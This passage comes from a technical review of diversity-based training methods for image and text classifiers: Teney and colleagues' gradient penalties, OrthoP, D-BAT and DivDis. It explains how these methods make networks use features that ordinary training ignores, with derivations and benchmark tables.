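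Teney and colleagues computed the projection with a model fitted to unlabelled images. They tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight directions along which a dataset varies most, and a variational autoencoder, which can follow a curved surface. Ross and colleagues had also used an autoencoder, but they took gradients only with respect to its compressed description of the image. Teney and colleagues found that such a strict rule made their networks too hard to train, and that a penalty discouraging departures from the manifold worked much better.

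The manifold's dimension limits how many networks can be independent on it. For the four-block images, which have 256 pixels each, the estimated dimension was about 24. Training 4 to 24 networks gave good results, and accuracy fell with more than 24, as the theory predicts.

The next table compares the methods on the four-block images. For each block, it gives the accuracy of the network that did best on it. Teney and colleagues prepared these images differently from the 2021 images, with smoother shrinking and more even contrast, so the figures are comparable only with each other.

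| Training method | Networks | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% |
| Dot product (2021) | 8 | 99.5% | 53.5% | about 53% | 50.5% |
| Dot product (2021) | 128 | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Squared cosine | 1,024 | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| Squared cosine and manifold | 8 | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
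| The same, then fine-tuned | 8 | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Ceiling | – | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

The 2021 penalty recovered almost nothing with only eight networks. Large collections were necessary because, as pictures of the gradients show, each network trained without the manifold penalty relied on only one or a few pixels. Adding the manifold penalty produced gradients that covered whole regions matching the blocks, even though these networks are not built to treat neighbouring pixels as related.

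Eight networks with the manifold penalty matched 128 without it on house numbers and vehicles, but were ten points worse on clothing. The fine-tuning step more than made up for this. It assigns each pixel to the network with the largest gradient there and hides it from the others by filling it with values from other images. Each network then trains on its own pixels without either penalty. Accuracy on vehicles rose to 94% of the way from chance to the ceiling. Accuracy on the digit also returned to 99.7%, which suggests that training under the penalty, rather than relying on different features, caused the four-point loss in 2021. The comparison doesn't include a fine-tuned version of the 128 networks, so part of the final lead may come from fine-tuning alone.

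The new method also had information that the old one lacked. For these images, Teney and colleagues fitted its manifold model to the training and test images together, without using the labels. The test images show the blocks in combinations that never occur in the training data, such as a 0 above a truck.

As a last step, they trained a new network on the pixels belonging to the two best networks, and repeated this two or three times. This raised average accuracy over the four blocks only from 84.8% to 85.4%, and each combined network still specialised in one block. Averaging the predictions of all the networks failed completely.

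### What a shared extractor may already have lost

Sharing an extractor limits how different the classifiers can be. If the extractor has discarded information about the animal and kept only the background, no penalty on the classifiers can recover it. This is most concerning for PACS, because its extractor had already been trained on PACS images in the ordinary way, which is what makes networks ignore features.

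In the 2021 paper's supplement, Teney and colleagues said that the line between extractor and classifier is somewhat arbitrary and that they drew it where their computing resources allowed. The penalty needs only a differentiable network, so it could in principle apply to complete ResNets. The method therefore does not depend on a shared extractor, but how much information a given extractor has lost remains an open question.

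In one 2022 experiment, Teney and colleagues passed the four-block images through a ResNet-18 that had been pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen. Ordinary classifiers trained on its features were at chance on vehicles, with 49.9% accuracy. Classifiers trained on images where only the vehicle predicted the label reached 89.9% from the same features, so the features contained information about vehicles that the ordinary classifiers did not use. This is limited evidence, because the ResNet-18 had learned from a broad collection of photographs, and nothing in that training encouraged it to discard vehicles in favour of digits.

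Camelyon17, the collection of tumour images from several hospitals, is a harder test because the extractors had learned from the same training images as the classifiers. Teney and colleagues froze the first of ten networks published by the benchmark's creators, all trained in the same way from different random starts, and trained 12 linear classifiers on its 1,024 features. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy on the unseen test hospital, with almost no variation between runs. The independence penalty alone raised the best classifier to 74.6%, and adding the manifold constraint brought it to 81.6%, so the frozen features contained useful information that the original classifier had not used. Fine-tuning and combination raised accuracy to 82.5%. NoisyStudent, an existing method that trains on its own labels for unlabelled images, scored higher, at 86.7%.

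Most of the other nine extractors gained less than the first, which gained 14.1 points. The average over all ten was 6.8 points, with one extractor gaining 15.1 and another only 0.9. The best classifier's accuracy ranged from 63.7% to 84.3%, depending on the extractor. All ten came from the same training data, so the random initialisation alone seems to determine much of what an extractor keeps. Teney and colleagues suggest applying the penalty while the extractor is training, which would take far more computation.

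That would require a separate extractor for each classifier. If several classifiers shared an extractor and the penalty could change it, the extractor could store the same feature in several places, and each classifier could use a different copy, as in the trick with even and odd pixels. The classifiers' gradients with respect to the extracted features would then be orthogonal, even though all the classifiers still depended on the background.

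Selecting a classifier was no easier on Camelyon17 than on the earlier datasets. The classifier that did best on one unfamiliar hospital was usually not the best on another, and accuracy on the familiar hospitals did not predict performance on either. A small labelled sample from the test hospital helped. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, accuracy on that sample had a 99.87% correlation with accuracy on the rest.

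They also tried the method on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, again with frozen image features. On yes/no questions whose answers are unusual for their type, accuracy was 66.5% for the best of three ordinary networks and 72.5% for the best of three trained with both penalties. On the full dataset, with questions of every kind, accuracy on unusual answers did not improve. It was 35.6% with ordinary training and between 33.8% and 35.2% with both penalties.

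One of their examples shows a limit of judging diversity by what networks respond to. Three networks had to determine whether a man next to a hammer was wearing glasses. They relied on different parts of the picture, but all wrongly answered yes.

### Removing the directions the first network used

OrthoP (Morwani et al., 2023) also works on frozen features and trains its networks one after another, an order that had failed in 2021. It removes whatever the first network relied on from the second network's input, rather than penalising the second network for resembling the first.

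This is possible because of how the simplicity bias shows up in networks with one hidden layer. Such a network first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so each hidden unit responds to one direction in the input space. If all the units' directions lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, the network barely responds to variation outside it. Morwani and colleagues define the bias as a network's dependence on only a few directions of the input when a new network could classify accurately from the rest.

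They found this pattern on real images. On Waterbirds, they trained a network with 100 hidden units on 2,048 features from a ResNet-50, and it classified 91.9% of the pictures correctly. When they kept a picture's values along just three directions and took the other 2,045 from a different picture, the network still gave the first picture's label 91.5% of the time. On binary Imagenette, a two-class set of photographs, a single direction was enough for 89.9% accuracy, compared with 93.1% on the intact features.

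OrthoP first trains a network in the ordinary way and uses PCA to find the main directions of its first layer of weights. It then removes the part of each input that lies along those directions and trains a second network on what is left. Finally, it averages the two networks' raw scores. In the two-coordinate example, a first network that uses only the background has weights along (0, 1). Removing that direction moves a cow on grass at (3, 2) and a cow on sand at (3, −2) both to (3, 0). The second network's inputs no longer contain the background, so it has to use the animal.

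Morwani and colleagues proved that the method separates the features completely for one family of artificial data. In these data, the coordinates are independent once the label is known, and only one of them allows a linear boundary between the classes. The first network depends only on that coordinate, and the second only on the others. The proof assumes an infinitely wide hidden layer and training that converges.

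The separation was only partial on images. The table compares training the second network separately and training it with OrthoP. Mistake diversity is the share of the more accurate network's errors that the other network does not make. The correlation is between the two networks' raw scores on examples with the same label.

| Dataset | Mistake diversity, separate | Mistake diversity, OrthoP | Score correlation, separate | Score correlation, OrthoP |
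|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 3.9% | 21.2% | 99.9% | 90.9% |
| Imagenette | 6.6% | 11.4% | 99.3% | 91.0% |
| Waterbirds | 2.9% | 14.5% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Stacked digits and vehicles | 0.0% | 5.6% | 99.8% | 78.7% |

The separately trained networks were almost copies of each other, as Shah and colleagues' experiments would suggest. Networks trained with OrthoP were less alike on every dataset, but on Waterbirds the less accurate network still made about 85% of the more accurate one's mistakes. One likely reason is that features such as the background affect many directions of a ResNet's output, so deleting three directions does not remove all information about the background. This would be a milder form of the problem that made sequential training fail in 2021, when each new network relied on another pixel of the same digit. The low mistake diversity on the stacked images is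 weaker evidence that the networks were alike, because networks that are over 99% accurate make few mistakes to compare, and the figure varied by about eight points between runs.

Averaging the two networks means the user doesn't have to make the choice that the 2021 and 2022 methods require, but the first network still influences the prediction. Morwani and colleagues added random noise to the ResNet features, and the pair withstood it much better than a pair of separately trained networks. Random noise disturbs every feature a little, whereas in a photograph of a waterbird on land, the background strongly suggests the wrong label. A pair could therefore do well on the noise test even if both networks still classified birds by their surroundings.

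## Training a second model to disagree on unlabelled data, 2022

The gradient penalties of Teney and colleagues act very close to the training photographs, in the hope that the networks will also give different answers on a photograph of a cow on a beach. If such photographs are available, even without labels, training can more directly penalise the networks for giving the same answer on them. Pagliardini and colleagues built D-BAT ("diversity by disagreement training") on this idea. It trains a first model in the ordinary way, then trains a second on the same labelled photographs with an added loss penalty for agreeing with the first on an unlabelled set.

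In the running example, the first model classifies by the background and labels a cow on sand as a camel. The second model can only disagree by labelling it a cow. It also has to label the training photographs correctly, and it can do both by classifying by the animal.

A penalty on matching answers still applies when two networks use different pixels of the same background, since both label a cow on sand as a camel. This may be why D-BAT can train its models one after another, which had not worked for Teney and colleagues in 2021. Both models are complete networks, so the second does not depend on features extracted by the first.

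### From a worst-case bound to a loss function

Pagliardini and colleagues derived the method from a bound on the first model's error. Let *L*(*h*₁, *h*₂) be the share of examples in the new distribution on which models *h*₁ and *h*₂ predict different labels. Let *H* be the set of all models that fit the training labels as well as possible. The derivation assumes that at least one of them, *h**, is also as good as possible on the new distribution. Without some such assumption, the training data would be no guide to the new task. Then:

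error of *h*₁ on the new distribution = *L*(*h*₁, *h**) ≤ max *L*(*h*₁, *h*₂) over all *h*₂ in *H*

We do not know which member of *H* is *h**, but the first model's disagreement with *h** can be no greater than its largest disagreement with any member of *H*. Calculating this upper bound requires no labels from the new distribution.

In the earlier set of 1,000 photographs, animal and background conflict in 250. If *H* contains only the animal classifier and the background classifier, the two disagree on 250 photographs, so the background classifier's error is at most 25%. Its error is exactly 25% if the task is to recognise animals and zero if the task is to sort photographs by terrain, so the bound holds in both cases.

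Real networks can represent many more functions. One of them might fit every training photograph and give the opposite of the first model's answer on every unlabelled one, as long as something distinguishes the two sets. The bound would then be 100%, which holds for any classifier. Earlier theory on adapting models to new data used a similar quantity, the discrepancy, without requiring *h*₂ to fit the training labels. This requirement tightens the bound when the two tasks are closely related.

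The second model in D-BAT is an attempt to find the *h*₂ at which the maximum occurs. The two models should then lie far apart among those that fit the training data, which makes it more likely that one of them is close to *h**. To get a loss that gradient descent can minimise, Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the maximum of disagreement with a minimum of agreement, and the strict requirement to fit the training labels with a weighted sum:

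loss of *h*₂ = classification loss on labelled examples + α · agreement with *h*₁ on unlabelled examples

### The agreement term

For two classes, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the two models give to class 1 on an unlabelled example. The agreement term is

*A* = −ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂].

The expression in brackets is the probability of getting two different labels if you draw one independently from each model's predicted distribution.

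| First model, *p*₁ | Second model, *p*₂ | Probability of different labels | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | any value | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The penalty grows without limit as the probabilities both models assign to the same label approach 1. When the first model assigns equal probability to each label, the penalty is the same whatever the second model predicts, so these examples have no effect on training.

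The weight α matters because most unlabelled sets also contain examples on which the two features agree. Suppose that half the training photographs and a quarter of the unlabelled ones show cows on grass, that nothing else distinguishes the two groups, and that the first model is certain they are cows. If the second model gives "cow" a probability of *q*, these photographs contribute

−½ ln *q* − ¼ α ln(1 − *q*)

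to its loss, which is lowest at *q* = 2/(2 + α). At α = 0.01 the second model is 99.5% sure of the right answer, and at α = 1 it is 67% sure. Above α = 2 it labels cows on grass as camels, against the training labels.

The values of α that worked best in the experiments ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 1. Pagliardini and colleagues found that α should be smaller when the unlabelled images resemble the training images, since the second model might otherwise have to make mistakes to disagree. Larger networks also needed a smaller α. They attribute this to large networks being able to disagree more easily without using a different feature.

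### More classes and more models

With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the label to which one of the models gives the highest probability and groups all the others into a single "not this label" class, so that the two-class formula applies. Suppose the labels are cow, camel and horse, and the first model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the second model gives "cow" a probability of 0.2, the probability of different labels is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the penalty is 0.48. The penalty is the same however the second model divides the remaining 0.8 between "camel" and "horse". Disagreeing with the first model therefore no longer determines the second model's answer, which has to come from what it learned on the labelled examples.

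For a larger ensemble, each new model's penalty is averaged over all earlier models. Two models can also be trained together on the sum of their classification losses and the agreement term, which is the version the derivation reaches first. Pagliardini and colleagues found that joint training sometimes worked but was unstable. This may be because each model's penalty depends on another model that is still changing, whereas in sequential training the first model stays fixed.

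Their second objection to joint training was that it can miss the simplest solution. In a two-dimensional example, a vertical line separates the classes, and so do more complicated horizontal boundaries. Sequential training found the vertical line and then a horizontal alternative. Joint training found two different models, both more complex than the vertical line. Nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious, so the simplest model may be the right one.

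### Two binary features, case by case

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that D-BAT recovers the second feature in a small idealised case with two binary features and a binary label, all three equal in every training example. The first model has learned to predict the label with complete certainty from one feature alone. The table shows the proof applied to the cow and camel photographs, with the background as the first model's feature.

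| Photograph | First model | What determines the second model's answer | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Training label | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Training label | Camel |
| Cow on sand | Camel | Penalty on agreement | Cow |
| Camel on grass | Cow | Penalty on agreement | Camel |

The second model's answer matches the animal in every row. Because the first model is certain, the agreement term is just the negative logarithm of the probability that the second model gives to the other label. If the two kinds of conflict are equally common, the average penalty is

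½[−ln *P*₂(cow, for a cow on sand) − ln *P*₂(camel, for a camel on grass)],

which reaches its minimum of zero when both probabilities are 1.

This works because there are only two labels and two features. When the features conflict, one indicates "cow" and the other "camel", so contradicting the first feature means following the second. The argument would fail with a third feature. Suppose every cow in the training data also wears a bell. The first model labels everything on sand as a camel, so on sand the second model has to answer "cow" for both a cow without a bell and a camel with one, which it can't do using the animal alone or the bell alone.

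The proof also uses an unlabelled set in which every example is a conflict (a mix rate of 1). The theorem describes the unlabelled distribution as uniform over all combinations of features and label that are absent from the training data. Literally, this includes cows on grass with the label "camel". The model isn't given the label, so these are the same photographs as in the training data. The penalty on them would be infinite for a second model that fits the training labels with certainty. Real unlabelled sets contain such photographs, which is one reason the mix rate matters.

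### Results on images

Three of the six datasets in the main experiments have completely correlated features. In the coloured digits, each digit always has its own colour in training, but the colours are random in the test images. The other two contain images of digits stacked with images of clothing or vehicles. The remaining three are Waterbirds, Office-Home and Camelyon17.

Pagliardini and colleagues tried unlabelled sets with the same distribution as the test images and unlabelled sets from elsewhere. For the second kind, they used coloured digits from 5 to 9 for a task with only the digits 0 to 4, stacked images whose lower half showed other kinds of clothing or other CIFAR-10 categories such as frogs and cats, artworks for Office-Home, and images from another hospital for Camelyon17. The table gives the test accuracy of the better of two models.

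| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled set like the test images | D-BAT, unlabelled set from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% (27.1% with five digits) | 90.2% | 90.1% (five digits) |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% (51.7% in the second set-up) | 51.1% | 51.7% |
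| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

D-BAT recovered most of the ignored feature on the coloured digits and the clothing images, using only two networks. It recovered less on the vehicles. GoogLeNet had reached 95.4% accuracy on the car and truck pictures alone. D-BAT closed about half of the gap between chance and that accuracy with unlabelled test images, and less than a fifth with pictures of frogs and cats. This comparison somewhat understates the result, because D-BAT used a variant of LeNet, a much smaller network that would probably not reach 95.4% on vehicles either.

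The better model was chosen by its accuracy on labelled validation images. For the three artificial datasets, the spurious feature was random in these images too. The user therefore needs some labels from a distribution where the features can indicate different classes, although choosing between two models takes far fewer labels than choosing among 96.

Pagliardini and colleagues also compared D-BAT with the gradient penalty from 2021, on images with a 0 or 1 above a 7 or 9. With two classifiers, the gradient penalty either recovered little of the lower digit or lost accuracy on the original task, while D-BAT's second model did well on both. This shows that D-BAT needs fewer models, but it is a weak test of the gradient penalty, which needs far more than two, and D-BAT also had unlabelled images in which the two digits conflicted. On the same images, Pagliardini and colleagues tried a method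 that searches inside a trained network for a smaller network free of the bias. It did no better than chance, apparently because the trained network had learned nothing about the lower digit.

The gains on natural images varied widely. On Waterbirds, D-BAT added 2.7 points of average accuracy. In the version used here, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, so ordinary training already had some exceptions to learn from. On Office-Home, the differences were within the variation between runs.

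The largest gain was on Camelyon17, where unlabelled images from the test hospital raised accuracy from the 80.3% of ordinary training to 93.1%. Teney and colleagues had reached 82.5% in 2022, but from a lower baseline of 68.4%. The best penalty weight α for this dataset was 10⁻⁶, so a penalty of 1.71 adds less than two millionths to the loss. So small a term seems unlikely to have much effect until the classification loss is almost zero. The experiment therefore provides weaker evidence about why the second model improved than the experiments on artificial images do.

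Averaging the two models' predictions gave 87.5% accuracy on Waterbirds and 91.9% on Camelyon17, lower than the better model alone, as would be expected if one model still relied on a spurious feature. On Office-Home, the average reached 52.7%, which was better than either model but only slightly above an ordinary ensemble's 52.0%. D-BAT ensembles of five models also outperformed ordinary ones on Waterbirds and Office-Home.

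### Uncertainty on unfamiliar images

Disagreement can also help when no member of the ensemble is right. If one model gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, which is a sign not to trust the prediction.

To test this, Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with the digits 2 to 9 as the unlabelled set. They then blended a 0 and a 1 in varying proportions, including some below 0% and above 100%, which give unnatural images. Ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the point where their answer changed from 0 to 1. D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about images far beyond either digit, although how uncertain they were varied a good deal between runs. Both kinds of pair were about 99% accurate on real digits.

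In a second experiment, they trained ensembles of four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as the unlabelled set, and tested on CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. Ordinary ensembles still gave many of their predictions a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles gave most of theirs a probability below 0.7. D-BAT reduced accuracy on the five training classes from 92% to 91.2%.

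*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses a similar method to detect unfamiliar images in remote sensing. It trains several heads to agree on clean training images and disagree on blurred copies, so the method doesn't require a separate unlabelled set.

### Telling the two sets apart

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails to produce different features when distinguishing the unlabelled set from the training set is easier than learning another feature. In the stacked images, for example, the lower half is always a car or a truck in training, but in one of the unlabelled sets it is a frog, a cat or some other category. A second model could use the digit whenever the lower half is a vehicle, and the opposite of the digit whenever it is an animal. It would then fit every training label and disagree with the first model on those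 unlabelled images without learning to tell a car from a truck.

This trick is much harder when the unlabelled images also show cars and trucks, because only the combination of digit and vehicle distinguishes the two sets. To recognise an unfamiliar combination, a model must identify the vehicle. The drop from 73.3% to 58.0% is consistent with this explanation, but images of frogs and cats may also provide less information about the difference between cars and trucks.

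The choice of unlabelled set therefore matters a great deal. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training without unlabelled data, by searching for a small change to each training point that would make the two models disagree. This worked in their two-dimensional example but not for deep networks on images, where a tiny, meaningless change to the pixels is usually enough to produce disagreement.

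They also point out that complexity alone doesn't make a feature better. The aim is to find the correct model among the few simplest ones that fit the data, instead of always accepting the simplest.

### Whether the loss maximises disagreement

D-BAT is meant to increase the number of unlabelled examples on which two models predict different labels. Gradient descent cannot use that number directly because it changes in jumps as the weights change, so D-BAT uses the smooth agreement term as a substitute, or surrogate loss. A surrogate loss is Bayes consistent if fully optimising it always fully optimises the true objective too, given unlimited data and models that can represent any function.

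Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, trained a second classifier to disagree with a finished one in order to estimate how badly the finished one might do on new data. They objected that D-BAT's term is not convex in the model's raw scores and does not bound the number of agreements from above. Their loss compares the score of the first model's label with the average score of the other labels, and training with this loss produced more disagreement in their tests. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, used disagreement to detect harmful differences between new data and the training data. Their loss rewards the second model for spreading its probability evenly over all labels except the first model's.

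Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025) that neither of these losses is Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes. For example, suppose there are ten labels, an image occurs in both the training set and the unlabelled set, and disagreeing on it counts twice as much as agreeing after weighting by α. The true objective then favours disagreement, but Ginsberg and colleagues' loss is lowest when the second model assigns a probability of one third to the first model's label and about 0.07 to each of the other nine. The first model's label is still the most likely, so the two models agree.

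The proof does not cover D-BAT's loss. The paper's abstract refers to "existing surrogates" in general, but Marchant and colleagues say of D-BAT's loss only that it lacks a formal guarantee. They propose a new loss, −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the second model gives to the first model's label. This loss is consistent when there are two classes. D-BAT's term equals it when the first model is completely certain, so D-BAT's loss is also consistent in that two-class case.

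A short calculation shows that D-BAT's loss is not quite consistent, even for two classes, when the first model is less than certain. Let *r* be the weight of agreeing on an image divided by the weight of disagreeing. Under the true objective, disagreeing is better whenever *r* is below 1. But if the first model is 90% sure of its label, the second model that minimises D-BAT's loss disagrees only when *r* is below 0.8. At 99%, the threshold is 0.98, so the error is negligible for a confident model.

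Marchant and colleagues state that their loss is consistent for any number of classes, but the example with ten labels casts doubt on this. The new loss is also lowest when the first model's label has a probability of one third, however the rest is divided. If the other nine labels share the rest evenly, the first model's label is still the most probable, so the models agree even though the loss is at its minimum. The guarantee seems to need a further condition that rules out such divisions. In practice, the new loss found at least as much disagreement as Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and distribution shift.

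These inconsistencies probably matter little for recovering an ignored feature, because they arise only for images that could come from either set. One example is a cow on grass, which an animal classifier and a background classifier should label the same way. If α is large enough for the true objective to favour disagreement on such images, a second model that maximised that objective perfectly would label cows on grass as camels.

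## Independent output heads and how to choose among them, 2022–2023

D-BAT trains a complete network for each model, one after another. DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"), which Lee and colleagues developed at about the same time, trains all its models together as heads, which are small output networks on top of a shared feature extractor. On the unlabelled set, D-BAT rewards the second model for contradicting the first, while DivDis rewards heads for making statistically independent predictions, so that knowing one head's prediction doesn't help in guessing another's.

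A shared extractor that is still training could get around the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues by storing the background in two places. This does not work in DivDis, because two heads that use copies of the background still make the same predictions.

### Mutual information between two heads

DivDis measures dependence by mutual information. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of unlabelled photographs on which head 1 predicts label *a* and head 2 predicts label *b*, and let *p*₁(*a*) and *p*₂(*b*) be the shares for each head alone. The mutual information is

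*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) ln [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*₁(*a*) *p*₂(*b*))],

summed over all pairs of labels. If the heads are independent, every *p*(*a*, *b*) equals *p*₁(*a*) *p*₂(*b*), so every logarithm is zero. Real heads give probabilities instead of definite labels, so the algorithm multiplies the two heads' probabilities for each photograph and averages the products over a batch.

Suppose each head answers "cow" for half of the photographs and "camel" for the other half.

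| Relation between the heads | Both "cow" | Both "camel" | "Cow", then "camel" | "Camel", then "cow" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Full opposition | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0.69 |
| Independence | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |

Under full agreement, each of the two non-zero terms is ½ ln(½ / ¼), and they sum to ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Full opposition gives the same sum because the same two terms appear in different cells.

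Lee and colleagues rejected disagreement alone as a goal because a head can reverse every prediction of the background classifier on the unlabelled set and still rely only on the background. Pairing that head with the background classifier minimizes D-BAT's agreement penalty but maximizes the mutual information between their predictions.

Requiring two heads to make independent predictions can lead one of them to classify by the animal. Suppose the unlabelled set contains the four combinations of animal and background in equal numbers, and the first head classifies by the background. The second head must label cows on grass "cow" and camels on sand "camel", since these look like the training photographs. It therefore labels at least half of the photographs on grass "cow", and at most half of those on sand. Independence requires these two shares to be equal, so both must be exactly half. The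 second head must then label every camel on grass "camel" and every cow on sand "cow", so it classifies by the animal.

The argument depends on a mix rate of 0.5. If animal and background conflict in only a quarter of the photographs, the ideal pair of heads agrees on the other three quarters, and its mutual information is 0.13. If they conflict in every photograph, the ideal heads always disagree and receive the maximum penalty.

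### The full loss

A head can also become independent by ignoring its input. If it answers "cow" for every unlabelled photograph, its answers carry no information about the other head's, and the mutual information is zero. DivDis therefore has an optional second term, which compares the share of each label among a head's predictions with an expected share *p*(*y*), usually taken from the training set. The full loss is

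Σ (ordinary loss of each head) + λ₁ Σ *I*(head *i*, head *j*) + λ₂ Σ KL(label shares of head *i* ‖ *p*(*y*)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With two equally common labels, a head that always answers "cow" pays a penalty of 0.69 before weighting.

The second term also penalizes a less obvious pair of heads, in which one predicts "cow" whenever animal and background conflict and the other predicts "camel". Both would fit the training photographs and they would disagree on every conflict, but neither would have isolated a feature. At a mix rate of 0.5, their mutual information is only 0.08, but each head would predict one label three quarters of the time, for which the second term adds 0.13 per head.

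Neither term penalises a head that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 on every unlabelled photograph. To fit the training labels as well, such a head would have to tell the training photographs from the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues had warned of the same weakness in D-BAT.

Each training step needs one labelled and one unlabelled batch, so it takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary step. Extra heads add little to either.

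### Three ways to choose a head

If the first stage succeeds, the network has one head that classifies by the animal and another that classifies by the background. The second stage needs outside information to choose between them, and Lee and colleagues propose three sources.

In active querying, the algorithm adds up the differences between the heads' predictions for each unlabelled photograph and asks a person to label those with the largest totals. It then keeps the head that is right most often. Ideally, one label for a cow on sand would be enough, but most of the experiments used 16 labels.

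In random querying, people label photographs drawn at random. They can do this before training, but they will spend part of their effort on photographs of cows on grass, which every head classifies correctly.

The last option needs no labels from the new distribution. It uses Grad-CAM, a visualisation technique that highlights the regions of an image that most influence a prediction, so a person can see which head responds to the animal. Software could make the same comparison if the dataset already has object outlines. On the stacked digits and vehicles, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, even though both gave the same label. This works when the features occupy different parts of the image, but it would be less useful for a feature such as the overall colour of a tissue sample.

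For random querying, Lee and colleagues prove a bound. Let *N* be the number of heads and Δ the difference in error between the best head and the next best. To pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

*m* = 2(ln 2*N* − ln δ) / Δ²

random examples. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a sample is likely to stray from the true average, and asks that no head's measured error be off by more than Δ/2.

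If animal and background conflict in a quarter of the photographs, the background classifier has an error of 25% and the animal classifier has none, so Δ is 0.25. For 95% confidence, the bound requires 141 labels with two heads and 214 with twenty. The number of heads matters little because the bound depends on its logarithm, but halving Δ quadruples the number of labels required. The bound is very conservative here. When each classifier detects its own feature perfectly, one labeled photograph in which the features conflict is enough to identify the animal classifier, and 11 randomly chosen photographs include at least one such photograph with a probability of about 96%.

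### From two dimensions to stacked images

The simplest experiment used points in a plane. In training, one class filled the upper left quadrant and the other the lower right, so either a vertical or a horizontal boundary separated them perfectly. The unlabelled points came from all four quadrants. Two heads first learned nearly the same boundary, and their mutual information rose as their errors fell. After about 100 steps the heads diverged, one towards each boundary. A head still found the correct boundary, the vertical one, when Lee and colleagues added noise that made it slightly less accurate in training than the horizontal one.

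With 20 linear heads, the boundaries spanned the whole range that fitted the training data, including the diagonal that ordinary training would find. Using more heads covered more of the possible classifiers, but most of the heads blended the two features, because 20 heads cannot all be independent when there are only two coordinates.

On the stacked digits and vehicles, DivDis classified vehicles with over 75% accuracy, while ordinary training was at chance. D-BAT reached a similar 73.3%, and both methods used unlabelled images in which the digits and vehicles conflicted. DivDis needed only one actively chosen label to find the better head, or about 32 randomly chosen ones. Ordinary training caught up with DivDis as Lee and colleagues included more uncorrelated images in the training set.

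They also tried Teney and colleagues' four-block images, with unlabelled images in which the blocks varied independently. The table shows the best head or network for each block.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 16 separate networks | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks with shared weights | 99.7% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
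| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Ceiling | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The gradient penalty failed completely with shared weights, as expected from the argument about copied features. Four DivDis heads did slightly better than 16 separate networks on house numbers and clothing, with about a fifteenth of the parameters, but closed only 18% of the gap on vehicles. When the images were twice as wide and high, DivDis's results hardly changed, while models trained with the gradient penalty learned nothing beyond the digit. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of pixels, which affects a penalty on input gradients but not one on predictions. DivDis had an advantage in the comparison because it learned from unlabelled images, which the gradient penalty did not use.

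### Completely correlated photographs and text

For more realistic tests, Lee and colleagues used Waterbirds-CC and made completely correlated versions of two other benchmarks in the same way. They used the original validation sets as the unlabelled data. Four of the tasks come from CelebA and use pairs of attributes other than hair colour and gender. The third benchmark, MultiNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never" and "nothing", which are common in contradictions.

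The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO is an existing method that trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| Label and spurious feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth open, lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive, smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
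| Heavy make-up, big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Sentence relation, negation | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

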